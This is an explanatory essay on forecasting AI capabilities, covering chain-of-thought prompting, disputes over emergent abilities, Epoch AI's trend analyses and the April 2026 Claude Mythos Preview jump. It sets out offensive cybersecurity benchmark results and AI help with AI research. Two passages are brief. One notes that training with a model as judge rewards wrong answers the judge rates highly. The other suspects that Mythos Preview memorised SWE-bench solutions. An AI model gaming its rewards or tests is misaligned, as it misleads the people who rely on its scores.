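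In May 2022, Kojima, Gu and colleagues showed in *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners* that the examples were unnecessary. They put "Let's think step by step" after the question, let the model write, and then added a phrase such as "Therefore, the answer is" to get a final answer. This raised the accuracy of the same version of GPT-3 from 17.7% to 78.7% on the multi-step problems and from 10.4% to 40.7% on GSM8K.

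Part of such a gain can come from a poor baseline. On a set of yes-or-no questions, the step-by-step prompt seemed to raise GPT-3's score from 12.7% to 54.8%. But 12.7% is far below chance, which suggests the model was often failing to answer in the expected form. When Kojima and colleagues changed only the phrase that asks for the answer, the model scored 54.3% without steps, so the steps had added nothing. The arithmetic gain remained after the same change, with scores of 22.7% without steps and 79.3% with them.

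The jump was much smaller by AI Impacts' measure, which compares each record with the previous one. The previous record on GSM8K was 55%, from a version of GPT-3 that researchers had trained further on such problems and combined with a second model to check its answers. PaLM beat that record by two points and Codex by eight. The large jump was in what a general model could do with no extra training. Testing GPT-3 with the ordinary prompt would have revealed only a third of the GSM8K problems it could solve. A test score is therefore a lower bound on ability, and a better prompt may raise the score at any time.

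### Emergent abilities

Chain-of-thought prompting helped only models with roughly 100 billion parameters or more. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) soon included it in a longer list of abilities that large models have and smaller ones lack, which the paper calls emergent. Scores on these abilities stay near the level of guessing as model size increases, then rise sharply.

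"Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models" includes three-digit addition and subtraction among its examples of abilities that smaller models lack and larger ones have. GPT-3 models got almost none of these problems right below 13 billion parameters, and LaMDA models got almost none right below 68 billion. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test in 57 subjects, models with up to about ten billion parameters did no better than guessing, while models with 70 to 280 billion did much better.

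Such a pattern can mislead experts. In the Word in Context test, a model has to judge whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. The largest GPT-3 model failed, and its developers suspected that its basic design or training method was unsuitable. PaLM later passed with a similar design and about eight times as much training computation.

Emergence worried people concerned with AI safety. If small models show no sign of a dangerous ability, a developer could train a larger model and find that it has the ability before anyone has prepared for it.

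But these charts plot model size rather than time, and they contain few points. The GPT-3 family that outside researchers could test in early 2023 came in four sizes, and the largest was 26 times as big as the next largest. An ability that grew steadily between those two sizes would seem to appear all at once.

### All-or-nothing scoring

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argued that many of these jumps came from the scoring. Suppose a sum has a ten-digit answer and the test gives credit only if every digit is right. If the model gets each digit right with probability p, and the errors are independent, then

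score = p^10

The table shows the result as p rises.

| Chance of getting each digit right | Average digits right | Whole answers right |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5 | 0.1% |
| 60% | 6 | 0.6% |
| 70% | 7 | 3% |
| 80% | 8 | 11% |
| 90% | 9 | 35% |
| 95% | 9.5 | 60% |
| 99% | 9.9 | 90% |

When a model's per-digit accuracy rises from 50% to 70%, it gets an average of two more digits right in each ten-digit answer, but its score for fully correct answers barely changes. An increase from 80% to 95% adds only one and a half correct digits per answer, yet raises the score from 11% to 60%. Short tests make early progress even harder to detect. A model with 60% per-digit accuracy gets a whole answer right about once in 165 tries, so it would probably score zero on a 100-question test.

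Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge that digit errors aren't independent, but GPT-3's results roughly followed the formula. They tested the model's four sizes on two-digit multiplication and four-digit addition. When they scored whole answers as right or wrong, the ability seemed to appear suddenly. They then scored the same answers by how many corrections each one needed, and the improvement was smooth. When they added enough questions to measure very low scores, even the smallest model did better than chance.

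Schaeffer and colleagues also examined the claims of emergence on BIG-Bench, a collection of over 200 tasks. More than 92% of the claimed cases used one of two all-or-nothing measures, exact matches or multiple-choice marks. For LaMDA, the jumps disappeared under the Brier score, which measures how far the model's probabilities are from the right answer. The researchers also deliberately produced the same sharp upturn in image classifiers that improved smoothly with size, by giving credit only when a classifier labelled several pictures in a row correctly.

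Wei and colleagues had partly anticipated this. On six BIG-Bench tasks, they found that the probability models gave to the right answer was already rising at sizes where the score had not yet improved. They considered this an incomplete explanation, because emergence also occurred on multiple-choice questions, where partial credit is not an issue. Schaeffer and colleagues replied that multiple choice also has a threshold, since the mark changes from zero to one when the right option becomes more probable than the others.

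"Mirage" is a slightly misleading word for this. A model that gets eight digits right is of little use to someone who needs a correct ten-digit total, so for that person the jump from 11% to 60% is real. The same applies to a harmful task that fails if any of its ten steps goes wrong. Schaeffer and colleagues' argument is mainly that such jumps can be predicted, since anyone who had followed the accuracy on individual digits could have seen this one coming.

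### Sudden changes that better scoring does not remove

Schaeffer and colleagues claimed only that some reported cases were artefacts, and later research has found others that are not. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) compares models by how well they predict ordinary text instead of by size. On MMLU and a similar Chinese test, scores started to rise only once prediction error fell below a threshold. This threshold remained when the researchers measured performance by the probability of the right answer or by the Brier score.

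Even if the probability a model gives the right answer rises smoothly with scale, that doesn't guarantee a good forecast of its multiple-choice score. According to *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (2024), one reason is that the score also depends on the probabilities of the wrong options. Suppose a model gives the right answer a probability of 20% and the most likely wrong answer 15%, while a larger model gives them 30% and 35%. The larger model gives the right answer a higher probability, as forecast, but gets the question wrong because it gives a wrong answer an even higher one.

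Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) found in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* that sudden jumps can also come from luck. They trained hundreds of small networks of various sizes to add numbers of up to 35 digits, then tested them on 40-digit numbers. Networks of the same size differed only in their random starting point, yet at many sizes they split into two groups, one that had learned a general method and one that hadn't. The split remained when the researchers scored answers with a continuous measure of error instead of exact matches. The share of networks that succeeded rose gradually with size.

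A developer who trains only one model of each size can't see a gradual rise in the average score. If successful models score 90% and unsuccessful ones 0%, and moving to a larger size raises the chance of success from 30% to 70%, the average score rises from 27% to 63%. But the developer has a 49% chance of seeing a jump from 0% to 90%, a 42% chance of seeing no change, and a 9% chance of seeing a drop from 90% to 0%.

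Zhao and colleagues saw the same split in real language models. They partly reset 80 copies of a model with half a billion parameters and retrained them on a mixture of news and MMLU questions. Some copies scored close to zero, while others scored at least 25%, the score expected from guessing. All the copies of a model three times as large scored around 25% or higher. The ability involved was modest, since the failing copies mostly hadn't learned to answer in multiple-choice form.

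Some of these changes are visible inside the network. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (Baherwani, Chen and colleagues, 2026) examined ten training runs at each of five sizes of Pythia, an open family of language models. One task was to continue a repeated sequence of numbers. Each run that learned it did so abruptly, but at a different point in training. Some of the smaller models never learned it, but all ten runs did at each of the two largest sizes.

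The change coincided with a shift in attention, the mechanism that selects which earlier words the network uses. Baherwani and colleagues copied the attention patterns from just after the change into the model from just before it. This alone gave it most of the ability, which is good evidence that the obstacle had been learning which words to use. However, the tasks are very simple, and the largest of these models has 410 million parameters, less than a thousandth as many as PaLM.

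*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research into how models work internally, concludes that the choice of measure explains some but not all reported cases of emergence. Sudden gains in individual abilities can coexist with smooth progress on broad benchmarks, because many small abilities that appear at different times add up to a gradual rise. A single ability is harder to predict. Scoring with partial credit gives early warning if the task is a long chain of steps and the model is slowly improving at them, but it gives less warning if the model lacks one essential piece. Because luck also plays a role, one model's failure at a dangerous task is weak evidence that the next model, or even another model of the same size, would fail too.

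### The first reasoning models

For two years, models wrote out their steps mainly because users asked them to. In September 2024, OpenAI released o1-preview and o1-mini, the first reasoning models, which write long chains of steps by default. Developers train such models with reinforcement learning. The model attempts a problem many times, a program checks the answers, and training makes the successful chains more likely. A reasoning model uses far more computation per question because it may write thousands of words before it answers.

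Epoch AI's data from September 2026 show the size of this jump on the ECI, its combined score for general capability. Epoch AI fitted a straight line to the ten record-setting models without built-in reasoning, from GPT-4 in March 2023 to GPT-4.5 in February 2025, and found a rise of about 6.4 points a year. The table compares this trend line, extrapolated after February 2025, with some record-setting reasoning models.

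| Reasoning model | Release | ECI | Old trend | Lead at the old pace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1-mini | September 2024 | 136.6 | 132.6 | 8 months |
| o1 | December 2024 | 142.7 | 134.3 | 16 months |
| o3 | April 2025 | 147.1 | 136.4 | 20 months |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 150.0 | 138.4 | 22 months |
| Claude Fable 5 | June 2026 | 162.5 | 143.7 | 35 months |

Epoch AI's trend line for reasoning models starts 4.7 points above the old one and rises faster, by about 14 points a year. The gap between the lines therefore kept growing, whereas a one-off jump would have left it constant. By June 2026, the initial jump accounted for only about a quarter of the gap, and the rest came from the faster rise.

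The first row of the table is the least certain. The 90% range for o1-mini's score is 133 to 138, and a new model on the old trend could have scored up to about 138 that month, so o1-mini's score alone did not prove that anything had changed. By December, o1 scored clearly above that range.

The size of the jump also depends on the baseline. Someone calculating it in September 2024 would have had data only from earlier models. From GPT-4 to Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the record had risen by three points a year. At that rate, o1-mini's jump was equal to two years of progress instead of eight months.

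### Epoch AI's test for a change of pace

Fitting a line after seeing the data can make almost any history appear to contain a break. In April 2026, Epoch AI therefore tested how well different curves predicted data they had not been fitted to. It used four measures: the ECI, the logarithm of METR's time horizon, and two indexes it built, one from several mathematics benchmarks and the other from WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning problems that models solve by writing code.

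Epoch AI tried eight curves on each measure. One was a straight line, implying a constant pace; another used separate lines for reasoning models and other models; and a third allowed a bend at any date. The other five grew steadily steeper, the most extreme being a hyperbola that would reach infinity on a particular date. To test the curves on the ECI, Epoch AI first fitted each one to models up to June 2024 and measured its prediction error over the next six months. It then added one more model and repeated the process. Curves that overfit past data tend to do badly on this kind of test.

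The pair of separate lines predicted best on the ECI, the time horizon and the mathematics index. On these measures, reasoning models brought a one-off jump, then improved two to three times as fast as other models. On WeirdML, a single straight line predicted best, with no sign of acceleration.

The evidence for an acceleration is stronger than the evidence for its shape. Several of the steepening curves did nearly as well as the separate lines, so Epoch AI couldn't settle on a precise growth rate. The separate lines also had the advantage of using a label for each model, which the other curves did not use. The main conclusion held when Epoch AI prepared the data in other ways, such as using only the main numbered releases of three companies.

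The WeirdML result is weaker because the benchmark has only about a year of data from before reasoning models, so a real acceleration could have gone undetected.

### The cause of the acceleration

Another analysis by Epoch AI seems to date the acceleration too early for reasoning models to have caused it. Epoch fitted two connected lines to the 17 models that set ECI records between December 2021 and December 2025. The lines fit best when they met at 8 April 2024, with the pace rising from 8.3 to 15.5 points a year. The 90% range for that date runs from March 2023 to 19 August 2024, which is before the first reasoning models came out on 12 September 2024.

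Some of this mismatch probably comes from the method. The two lines have to meet, so the fit can't represent a sudden jump. If progress jumps upwards and then continues at a faster rate, a connected line has to steepen before the jump to reach the higher level. For example, Epoch AI's later lines for the two kinds of model meet, when extended backwards, in early February 2024, seven months before the first reasoning model. A bend in April 2024 is therefore compatible with a jump in September. The same method puts the change in METR's time horizon in October 2024, a month after the release of o1-preview.

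But progress also seems to have sped up in 2024 among models without built-in reasoning. In Epoch AI's September 2026 data, GPT-4 scores 126.2 and Claude 3 Opus, which came out almost a year later, scores 126.5. GPT-4.5 followed a year after that with 137.6. The best score for this kind of model hardly moved in one year, then rose by 11 points in the next. GPT-4's score is uncertain by four or five points in either direction, so the contrast may be exaggerated. Still, it suggests that long written reasoning was not the only cause of the speedup.

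Epoch AI lists three changes that happened within a few months of each other: heavier use of reinforcement learning after initial training, more computation per answer, and models that write out their reasoning. Reinforcement learning can also improve a model that answers without writing out its reasoning, which might explain part of the early rise.

Comparing models built from the same base comes closest to isolating the effect of reasoning training. The Chinese company DeepSeek released V3, a non-reasoning model, in December 2024 and R1, a reasoning model built from the same base, in January 2025. R1 scores 6.6 points higher on the Epoch Capabilities Index, equal to about a year of progress at the pace before reasoning models. Epoch AI's estimates imply that the additional training used only about 18% as much computation as training V3.

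In July 2025, the Chinese company Alibaba released two versions of a Qwen3 model, one that reasons at length and one that answers directly. The reasoning version scores 5.7 points higher.

These gains are close to the jump between Epoch AI's two lines, so reasoning probably accounts for most of the initial step. The pairs can't separate the effect of the training from that of the extra computation per answer, because both changed together. They also don't explain why progress stayed fast afterwards. The size of the gain also depends on the measure. R1's time horizon was 27 minutes and V3's was 18, a difference of about half a doubling, which is well within the uncertainty of both figures.

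### Why mathematics and programming gained most

Reinforcement learning needs a way to tell good attempts from bad ones. If a model solves a hard mathematics problem once in 20 tries, 1,000 attempts will produce about 50 correct solutions, and a program can pick them out with very little computation by comparing the final number with the known answer. For code, the program runs a set of tests. Business plans and legal arguments have no comparable check. An expert would have to read all 1,000 attempts, and experts often disagree. Developers can use another model as the judge, but then training also rewards wrong or weak answers that the judge rates highly.

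The method also needs some correct answers to start from, and chain-of-thought prompting had shown that large models could produce them. Wei and colleagues read 50 of LaMDA's correct answers to GSM8K problems and found sound reasoning behind all but two. A program that checks only the final answer will therefore mostly reward good reasoning, at least on problems like these, where a lucky guess is unlikely.

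Epoch AI warns that the three measures that accelerated are concentrated in mathematics and programming, which AI companies have deliberately targeted. Progress may have been slower on tasks that are harder to check. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) also found that letting models work through more steps had helped most on complex problems in mathematics, software engineering and science. Leading models still had trouble counting objects in a picture and recovering from simple mistakes in long tasks.

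However, automatic checking alone is not enough for progress to accelerate. A program can also score WeirdML, since each solution is code that sorts test examples into categories, either accurately or not. But a model gets only five attempts to submit working code and can't use outside tools. Epoch AI suggests that progress on WeirdML didn't accelerate because developers had not been training models for such conditions. If so, the acceleration elsewhere depended on what developers chose to train models for as well as on what they could check, and a jump in the ECI is a poor guide to performance on tasks outside that training.

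## The Claude Mythos Preview jump of April 2026

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview but did not release it to the public, because it considered the model's ability to attack software too dangerous. It gave access only to selected organisations, so that they could find and repair flaws in their own programs. The reasoning models of 2024 had come with a known change of method, but Anthropic has not explained what changed with Mythos Preview, so outsiders have had to rely mostly on its test scores.

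### What Anthropic measured

Anthropic tracks its progress with its own version of the ECI, which it calls the AECI. The calculation is the same, but most of the benchmarks are internal. According to the system card for Mythos Preview (the report on abilities and risks that a developer publishes with a new model), the AECI draws on about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks. Few models have results on both the internal and the public benchmarks, so the two sets are only loosely linked and AECI scores are not comparable with ECI scores.

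To check whether progress has sped up, Anthropic takes only those of its models that beat all its earlier ones and splits the series at one of them. It fits a line to each part and divides the later slope by the earlier one, so a ratio of two means the pace has doubled. Anthropic tried splitting at each of the last three models before Mythos Preview. *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, an online summary of the method, lists the results.

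| Break placed at | Points a year before | Points a year after | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 14.8 | 29.6 | 2.00 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 15.5 | 28.8 | 1.86 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 15.7 | 67.4 | 4.28 |

The earlier slope is almost the same in every row, so the old trend was steady. The later slope varies more than twofold because very few models determine it. When the break is placed at Opus 4.6, the later slope depends almost entirely on two models released two months apart.

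A simplified example shows how much the position of the break matters. Suppose the old trend is 15 points a year and the newest model is six points above it. The later line has to gain those six extra points between the break and the new model. If the break is six months before the model, the later line rises 12 points a year faster than the old trend, and the ratio of the new slope to the old is 1.8. For the same model and score, the ratio is 2.1 if the break is four and a half months before the model and 3.4 if it is two months before.

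A short interval also magnifies errors. If the new model's true lead could be anywhere from three to nine points, the ratio could be from 1.4 to 2.2 for the six-month interval and from 2.2 to 4.6 for the two-month interval.

Mythos Preview's score is quite uncertain, partly because most of Anthropic's benchmarks are too easy to measure the model precisely. Anthropic refitted the index 100 times, each time with a random 80% of the benchmarks, and describes the resulting error bars as "quite large". It considers the choice of benchmarks the greatest source of uncertainty, because another reasonable selection could make the model look stronger or weaker.

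Mythos Preview's lead over Opus 4.7 stayed about the same when Anthropic changed the benchmarks. In its system card for a later model, Claude Opus 4.8, Anthropic calculated scores from 11 evaluations instead of the usual 25. Mythos Preview scored 4.2 points higher than Opus 4.7 on this smaller set, and Anthropic's earlier figures imply a gap of about 4.5, although Anthropic chose both sets.

Any departure from the trend also appears in the slope ratio as a change of pace. A one-off shift would produce the same ratio as a lasting acceleration if Mythos Preview were the only model after it. Anthropic acknowledges this limit and says it does not know whether the faster trend will continue.

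### Five months ahead, or eight months in two

The distance from the old trend is easier to interpret than the slope ratio. Anthropic's system card for Opus 4.7, which a reader quotes in a comment on *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, fits one line to the eight record-setting models up to Opus 4.6. This line rises by 13.6 points a year, and Mythos Preview is 5.8 points above it:

lead = 5.8 ÷ 13.6 = 0.43 years, or about five months

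The article gives a larger figure of 8.6 months of progress, calculated by multiplying the two months between Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview by the highest slope ratio, 4.28.

The two figures differ partly because the 8.6 months cover all progress since Opus 4.6, including two months of progress that would have happened anyway. Subtracting those two months leaves a lead of 6.6 months.

The rest comes from the steep slope. Two months at 67.4 points a year would be a gain of 11 points, but the author could read a gain of only seven or eight off Anthropic's charts, and noted the mismatch. The gain was probably closer to eight, because if Opus 4.6 was on the trend line, Mythos Preview gained 2.3 points of expected progress plus its 5.8-point lead, or 8.1 in total.

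| Calculation | Progress in two months | Lead over the old trend |
|---|---|---|
| 7 points at 15.7 a year | 5.4 months | 3.4 months |
| 8 points at 15.7 a year | 6.1 months | 4.1 months |
| 8.1 points at 13.6 a year | 7.1 months | 5.1 months |
| 2 months × 4.28 | 8.6 months | 6.6 months |

Even the lowest row shows a large gain for two months, but "eight months in two" is the top of the range. The five-month lead deserves the most weight because it is based on the distance Anthropic itself reported from a line fitted through eight models.

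The lead also depends on which date counts as the release. *How good is Mythos?*, a sceptical analysis from May 2026, points out that comparisons usually date other models from their public release, but date Mythos Preview from its announcement. Companies often show a model to a few partners weeks before they release it. Dating Mythos Preview a month later would shorten its lead by a month.

### Comparison with other companies

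The AECI trend includes only Anthropic's models. A company that has fallen behind its rivals can rise far above its own trend by catching up, even if the best score in the field hardly moves.

*How good is Mythos?* estimates the model's score on the public ECI using Anthropic's published benchmark results and Epoch AI's code. The estimate is 160.35, about one month ahead of the trend for all companies, with a range from one month behind to 3.7 months ahead. Replacing a flawed programming benchmark and adding a few others increases the estimated lead to two months.

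Others converted Anthropic's scores to the public scale. Ramez Naam, a technology writer, found that Claude models had gone from well behind OpenAI's to narrowly ahead, but that the field as a whole had not accelerated. Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, doubted that Naam's analysis was meaningful. *How good is Mythos?* uses the same kind of conversion and gives a lead of 1.6 months. Todd writes in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that even this may be slightly too high, because Anthropic seems to have set the zero point of its scale incorrectly.

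In *Claude Mythos #3*, Zvi argues that Mythos Preview should be compared with earlier Claude models. They have tended to score lower on the ECI than their usefulness would suggest, and Mythos Preview probably has the same weak spots, so if it scores well anyway, something has changed. This is a good reason to use the AECI to predict Anthropic's next model. The trend across the field is a better guide to when any AI system will reach a certain level, and Mythos Preview was at most slightly ahead of that trend.

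### Possible explanations

The simplest explanation for the jump is the model's size. Mythos Preview is in a new tier above Opus, which had been Anthropic's largest. Todd notes that it costs about five times as much to use as Opus, which suggests it is about five times as large. Price is only rough evidence of size, because it also depends on profit margins and on how scarce computing power is. Zvi believes that Anthropic had found out how to train a model of this size usefully, and that the extra size and the time that had passed together explain the score.

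Anthropic may nevertheless have used a typical amount of training computation for the date. Greenblatt guessed that it used about 10^27 arithmetic operations, and *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* points out that the field's long-run trend predicts roughly the same amount. Anthropic could still have been above its own trend, but it has not published the figures needed to check.

If the model's size explains the jump, then the jump was a one-off shift that brought later progress forward. Anthropic could not repeat it every two months, because each further step would need a similar increase in computation.

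Anthropic credits human research for the jump. After interviewing the people involved, it concluded that it could "confidently" attribute the gains it had identified to their work, and that the AI models of the time had given no significant help. It gave some external reviewers more detail about the research but would not describe it publicly, so outsiders can't check the explanation. Anthropic concedes that this is the evidence it is least able to support in public. The research explanation is also compatible with the size explanation, since the research may have made a larger model work.

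Another possibility is that the AECI exaggerates the gain. Anthropic sees its internal benchmarks all the time and may train its models, deliberately or not, towards the skills they test. The mix of tests also matters. Todd's best guess is that the AECI contains more programming and agentic tasks, in which a model works through many steps with tools, while mathematics has more influence at the top of the public index. If so, a model that had improved mainly at programming would gain more on the AECI than on the public index.

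One public score, Mythos Preview's 93.9% on SWE-bench Verified, looks suspicious. The benchmark contains 500 problems from real software projects, and a program tests each solution. OpenAI audited 138 of the problems and found serious defects in 82 of them (59.4%), such as tests that reject correct solutions. Those 82 problems make up 16.4% of the benchmark, so a model that failed all of them could score at most 83.6%. To score 93.9%, Mythos Preview must have passed more than half of them.

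*How good is Mythos?* takes this as a sign that the model had memorised some solutions. Anthropic says memorisation is not the main explanation for the model's gains on the SWE-bench tests. A capable model might also guess the answer a badly written test requires. The article finds the model about three months ahead of trend on SWE-bench Pro, a separate benchmark with fewer known defects, so memorisation on one test would not explain the whole lead.

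### Whether AI sped up its own development

The explanation for the jump that would matter most for risk is that AI models had begun to speed up AI research, because each model could then help build the next one faster. In an informal poll on its messaging system, Anthropic asked its technical staff how much more productive they were with Mythos Preview than with no AI. The 130 responses varied widely, with a geometric mean of about 4x.

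Fourfold productivity does not mean fourfold progress, because researchers also need computing power to test their ideas. One simple way to express this is

speed of progress = (researchers' productivity)^e

where e is between zero and one. Greenblatt estimates that a fourfold gain in productivity would make progress 1.75 times as fast, which corresponds to an e of about 0.4. Productivity would then have to rise 5.6-fold to double the pace. Anthropic estimates that doubling the pace would take a gain roughly ten times larger than the one it observed, or about 40-fold. That corresponds to an e of about 0.19, and a fourfold gain would make progress only 1.3 times as fast.

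The two estimates lead to very different forecasts, but neither can explain Mythos Preview, because its developers had to work with earlier, weaker models. In February 2026 Anthropic's researchers said that Opus 4.6 made them about twice as productive, at the median. With Greenblatt's more generous value of e, that would speed up progress by about 30%. Over half a year of development, this would add less than two months of progress, even if the researchers had had Opus 4.6 throughout. Todd suspects that such surveys are too optimistic, since METR has found that programmers greatly overestimated how much AI helped them.

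In the first weeks of internal use, Anthropic's staff claimed several times that Mythos Preview had independently made a major research contribution. When the company followed up, it found that the contributions were real but smaller than people had thought. In some cases, the model had reliably carried out an approach that a person had specified.

The model's size and human research, perhaps as parts of one advance, are the most likely explanations for most of the jump. Help from AI probably contributed little. How large the jump looks also depends on the choice of benchmarks and on how much of it was Anthropic catching up with OpenAI.

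### Opus 4.7 and the old trend

Nine days after announcing Mythos Preview, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.7 to the public. Axios' *Anthropic releases Claude Opus 4.7, concedes it trails unreleased Mythos* (2026) reports that Opus 4.7 beat Opus 4.6 and the leading models from OpenAI and Google on several benchmarks but did not beat Mythos Preview. Opus 4.7 was 1.0 point above the old AECI trend line, a gap that is within the trend's error and equals less than a month of progress.

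Opus 4.7 was not well above the line, which is good evidence against the version of the acceleration story in which Anthropic had found a way to improve models of every size. In *Opus 4.7 Part 1*, Zvi takes this as support for the size explanation and treats the gap between Mythos and Opus 4.7 as a rough measure of how much the extra size contributed.

Opus 4.8 followed less than two months later and scored 1.4 points higher than Opus 4.7 on the same evaluations, which is about five weeks of progress at the old rate. The Opus models, at least, were still on the old trend at that point.

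The fact that Opus 4.7 was on trend doesn't show that the Mythos Preview result was a fluke, because a larger model can really be more capable than the trend predicts while a smaller one stays on it. It is also weak evidence about whether Mythos Preview was speeding up research. Anthropic had used Mythos Preview internally before announcing it, but probably not for long enough to affect a model released nine days later. Opus 4.7 would also have stayed on trend if a new research method only worked on very large models.

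Anthropic also says it tried to reduce Opus 4.7's cyber capabilities during training, according to *So Anthropic just launched Opus 4.7*. This may have lowered its score, but probably not by much, since Opus 4.7 did about as well as Opus 4.6 on cybersecurity tests.

Opus 4.7 had no effect on the slope ratios, because Anthropic's method excludes any model that doesn't set a record. The rule makes sense for tracking the company's best model, but it means one exceptional model can keep the ratio high even if every later release falls back to the old trend.

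### The 87-hour extrapolation

METR's time horizon offers a way to test the claim of eight months in two. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* assumed that time horizons would speed up as much as the AECI had. They had been doubling about every three months, so a 4.28-fold speedup would cut the doubling time to 0.7 months. Two months would then contain 2.86 doublings. Opus 4.6 had a horizon of about 12 hours, which gives

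12 × 2^2.86 = 87 hours

This is more than two working weeks. The author then calculated that if the horizon doubled every month for the rest of the year, it would reach about 11,000 hours, or more than five years of full-time work. The article calls this scenario unlikely and says nobody should put much confidence in extrapolations from so little data.

Other forecasts were lower. Todd expected about 40 hours, based on the correlation between AECI scores and time horizons. On the day of the announcement, *How Long Can Claude Mythos Work Alone?* (Donahue, 2026) predicted 16 hours from a similar relationship fitted to 14 reasoning models.

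METR had tested an early version of Mythos Preview in March. It estimated a time horizon of at least 16 hours, with a 95% interval of 8.5 to 55 hours, according to The Decoder's *METR says it can barely measure Claude Mythos*. METR issued its warning about measurements above 16 hours when it added the model to its chart in May. According to Todd, the longest task in the collection is 30 hours, so METR had few tasks that could show how far the model's time horizon exceeded 16 hours.

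The 87-hour forecast is outside METR's interval, but the test does not conclusively refute it, because METR tested an earlier version and its tasks could not have measured an 87-hour horizon. The result does not confirm a jump either. At the old doubling time of three months, the horizon would have risen from 12 to about 19 hours in two months, which is also compatible with METR's estimate. The interval runs from below Opus 4.6's horizon to more than four times that horizon, so it is compatible with both no progress and a large jump.

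Later evidence counts more heavily against the extrapolation. Faisal's report late in 2026 put the horizon of leading models at about a working week, which is less than half of the 87 hours and far below 11,000. The comparison is imperfect, because the tests had changed by then and some of the models came from other companies. But a horizon that doubled every month would have passed a working week long before then.

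### Cybersecurity tests

Anthropic's warnings about Mythos Preview mostly concerned cybersecurity. The company said the model was much better at both finding software flaws and exploiting them, which means turning them into working attacks. An attacker needs to do both, but the evidence for one claim is stronger than for the other.

Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) used a version of the ECI method to combine about fifteen cybersecurity benchmarks, most of which measure exploitation, into one index. Mythos Preview was seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% interval of 3 to 13 months. GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released within weeks of the announcement, was three months ahead, with an interval of 1 to 5 months.

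*How good is Mythos?* had reached a very different result a month earlier. Its pooled estimate put Mythos Preview 0.75 months ahead of trend and GPT-5.5 1.36 months ahead. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, had tested both models on a 32-step simulated attack on a company network. Mythos Preview finished it in three of ten attempts and GPT-5.5 in two. Opus 4.6 had never finished but had completed 28 steps in its best attempt, so even the first complete run was a small advance on earlier models.

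The two analyses disagree partly because there were two versions of Mythos Preview. Some testers had used an early checkpoint, a copy Anthropic saved before the model was finished. That version was about as good as GPT-5.5, and the sceptics had described it correctly. The version Anthropic gave its partners in April was much stronger. When *How good is Mythos?* appeared, no model had completed the institute's harder simulation. The April version later completed it in three of ten attempts, while every other model still failed.

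Benchmark saturation also hid the difference between Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. *How good is Mythos?* cited CyberGym, a benchmark of 1,507 known flaws, as its strongest evidence against a large jump. Mythos Preview scored 83.1% and GPT-5.5 scored 81.8%. Epoch AI thinks the benchmark is essentially saturated because its instructions are unclear and some descriptions are too vague for a model to identify the intended flaw. If so, two models of very different ability would both score in the low eighties. Newer, harder benchmarks did show a gap between the two models.

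Anthropic's results for its own models depend heavily on the test used. The company ran all three models below without the safeguards that normally block such requests.

| Test | Opus 4.7 | Opus 4.8 | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|
| CyberGym: known flaws reproduced | 73.1% | 78.8% | 83.1% |
| ExploitBench: average points out of 16 | 3.7 | 5.5 | 9.9 |
| Firefox test: at least a partial exploit | 35.2% | 68.8% | 86.8% |
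| Firefox test: a full exploit | 1.2% | 8.8% | 70.8% |

The last two rows come from the same attempts on the Firefox web browser. Mythos Preview leads Opus 4.8 by 18 percentage points with partial credit, and succeeds eight times as often if only complete exploits count. Multi-step tasks produce this pattern, as in the arithmetic problems where an answer earns no credit unless every digit is right.

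The blogger Scott Alexander, whom Zvi quotes, also attributes the apparent suddenness of the whole episode to how people measured it, since scores on an older benchmark, Cybench, had risen from 17% to 100% over eighteen months. Zvi replies that crossing a threshold is sometimes what matters in practice, such as for an attacker who needs a complete exploit. He also considers the gain in underlying skill unexpectedly large, and Epoch AI's seven-month figure supports this view.

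These tests still make exploitation easier than it usually is. The Firefox test leaves out some of the browser's defences, and nobody is defending the institute's simulated networks. Success there shows that the model could attack small, weakly protected systems, which is easier than breaking into well-defended ones.

### Finding unknown flaws

Epoch AI found no unsaturated public benchmark for finding flaws in source code, so it counted the flaws rated high or critical that 21 notable organisations reported. The count was 142% above the 2025 baseline in April 2026 and 262% above it, or about 3.6 times the baseline, in May. This probably understates the surge, because organisations often record flaws some time after finding them.

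The surge coincides with both Mythos Preview and a sharp rise in spending. Project Glasswing, Anthropic's programme for the selected organisations, offered up to $100 million of free use of its models, and OpenAI had a similar programme. Suppose an older model finds one serious flaw for every $1,000 of computing. A company that increases its budget from $10,000 to $36,000 will find 36 flaws instead of 10, even if the model hasn't improved. To isolate the model's contribution, someone would have to test an old and a new model on the same code with the same budget.

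Partners in the programme mostly praised the model. Mozilla, which makes Firefox, considered it as good as elite security researchers, though the model found no entirely new kinds of flaw. The security company Palo Alto Networks said that leading models had done a year's worth of testing in under three weeks, but this included OpenAI's models as well as Anthropic's. These companies had received free access, so they were not neutral.

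Earlier models were already good at finding flaws in software. The startup AISLE reported that even some small, freely available models could recognise several of the flaws Anthropic had used to show what Mythos Preview could do. Recognising a flaw may be easier than finding it in a large program, so the smaller models might not have discovered these flaws themselves. But many small models searching different parts of a program at once could make up for some of the difference.

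The most sobering result came from curl, a widely used program for transferring data over the internet. Mythos Preview found one low-severity flaw in it and raised four false alarms. Curl's code is among the most heavily checked in the world, and its maintainers had already used several AI tools on it. The lead maintainer saw no evidence that Mythos Preview found problems better than the earlier tools had.

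This result has two possible explanations. The earlier tools may have been nearly as good as Mythos Preview and left it little to find. Or curl may have had so few flaws left that even a much better model would have looked ordinary. Epoch AI leans towards the first explanation. Either way, most software has been checked far less than curl.

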